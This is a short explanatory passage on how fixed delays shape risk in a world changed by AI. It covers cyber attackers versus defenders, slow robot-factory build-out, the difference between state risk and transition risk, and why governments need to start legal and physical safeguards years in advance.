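Chan and colleagues think cyberattackers and defenders could both work as fast as AI allows, although slow decisions inside organisations may still hold defenders back. The fixed delays that matter most for safety are therefore those that affect attackers and defenders differently. For example, people will probably find it easier to keep control if robot factories take a long time to build, but a delay in making vaccines leaves them exposed for longer.

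A delay can increase the risk of disaster even when it affects everyone equally. Sandberg uses Bostrom's distinction between a "state risk", which lasts as long as a dangerous situation does, and a "transition risk", which comes from changing to a new situation. Extra time to prepare reduces a transition risk, but a state risk accumulates over time. If a dangerous situation carries a 1% chance of disaster each year, the total chance is about 5% over five years and nearly 10% over ten.

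Chan and colleagues say that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to set up, so many preparations need to start now. A government has to start on a safeguard before it can be sure of needing it, as with a transformer that takes years to arrive.
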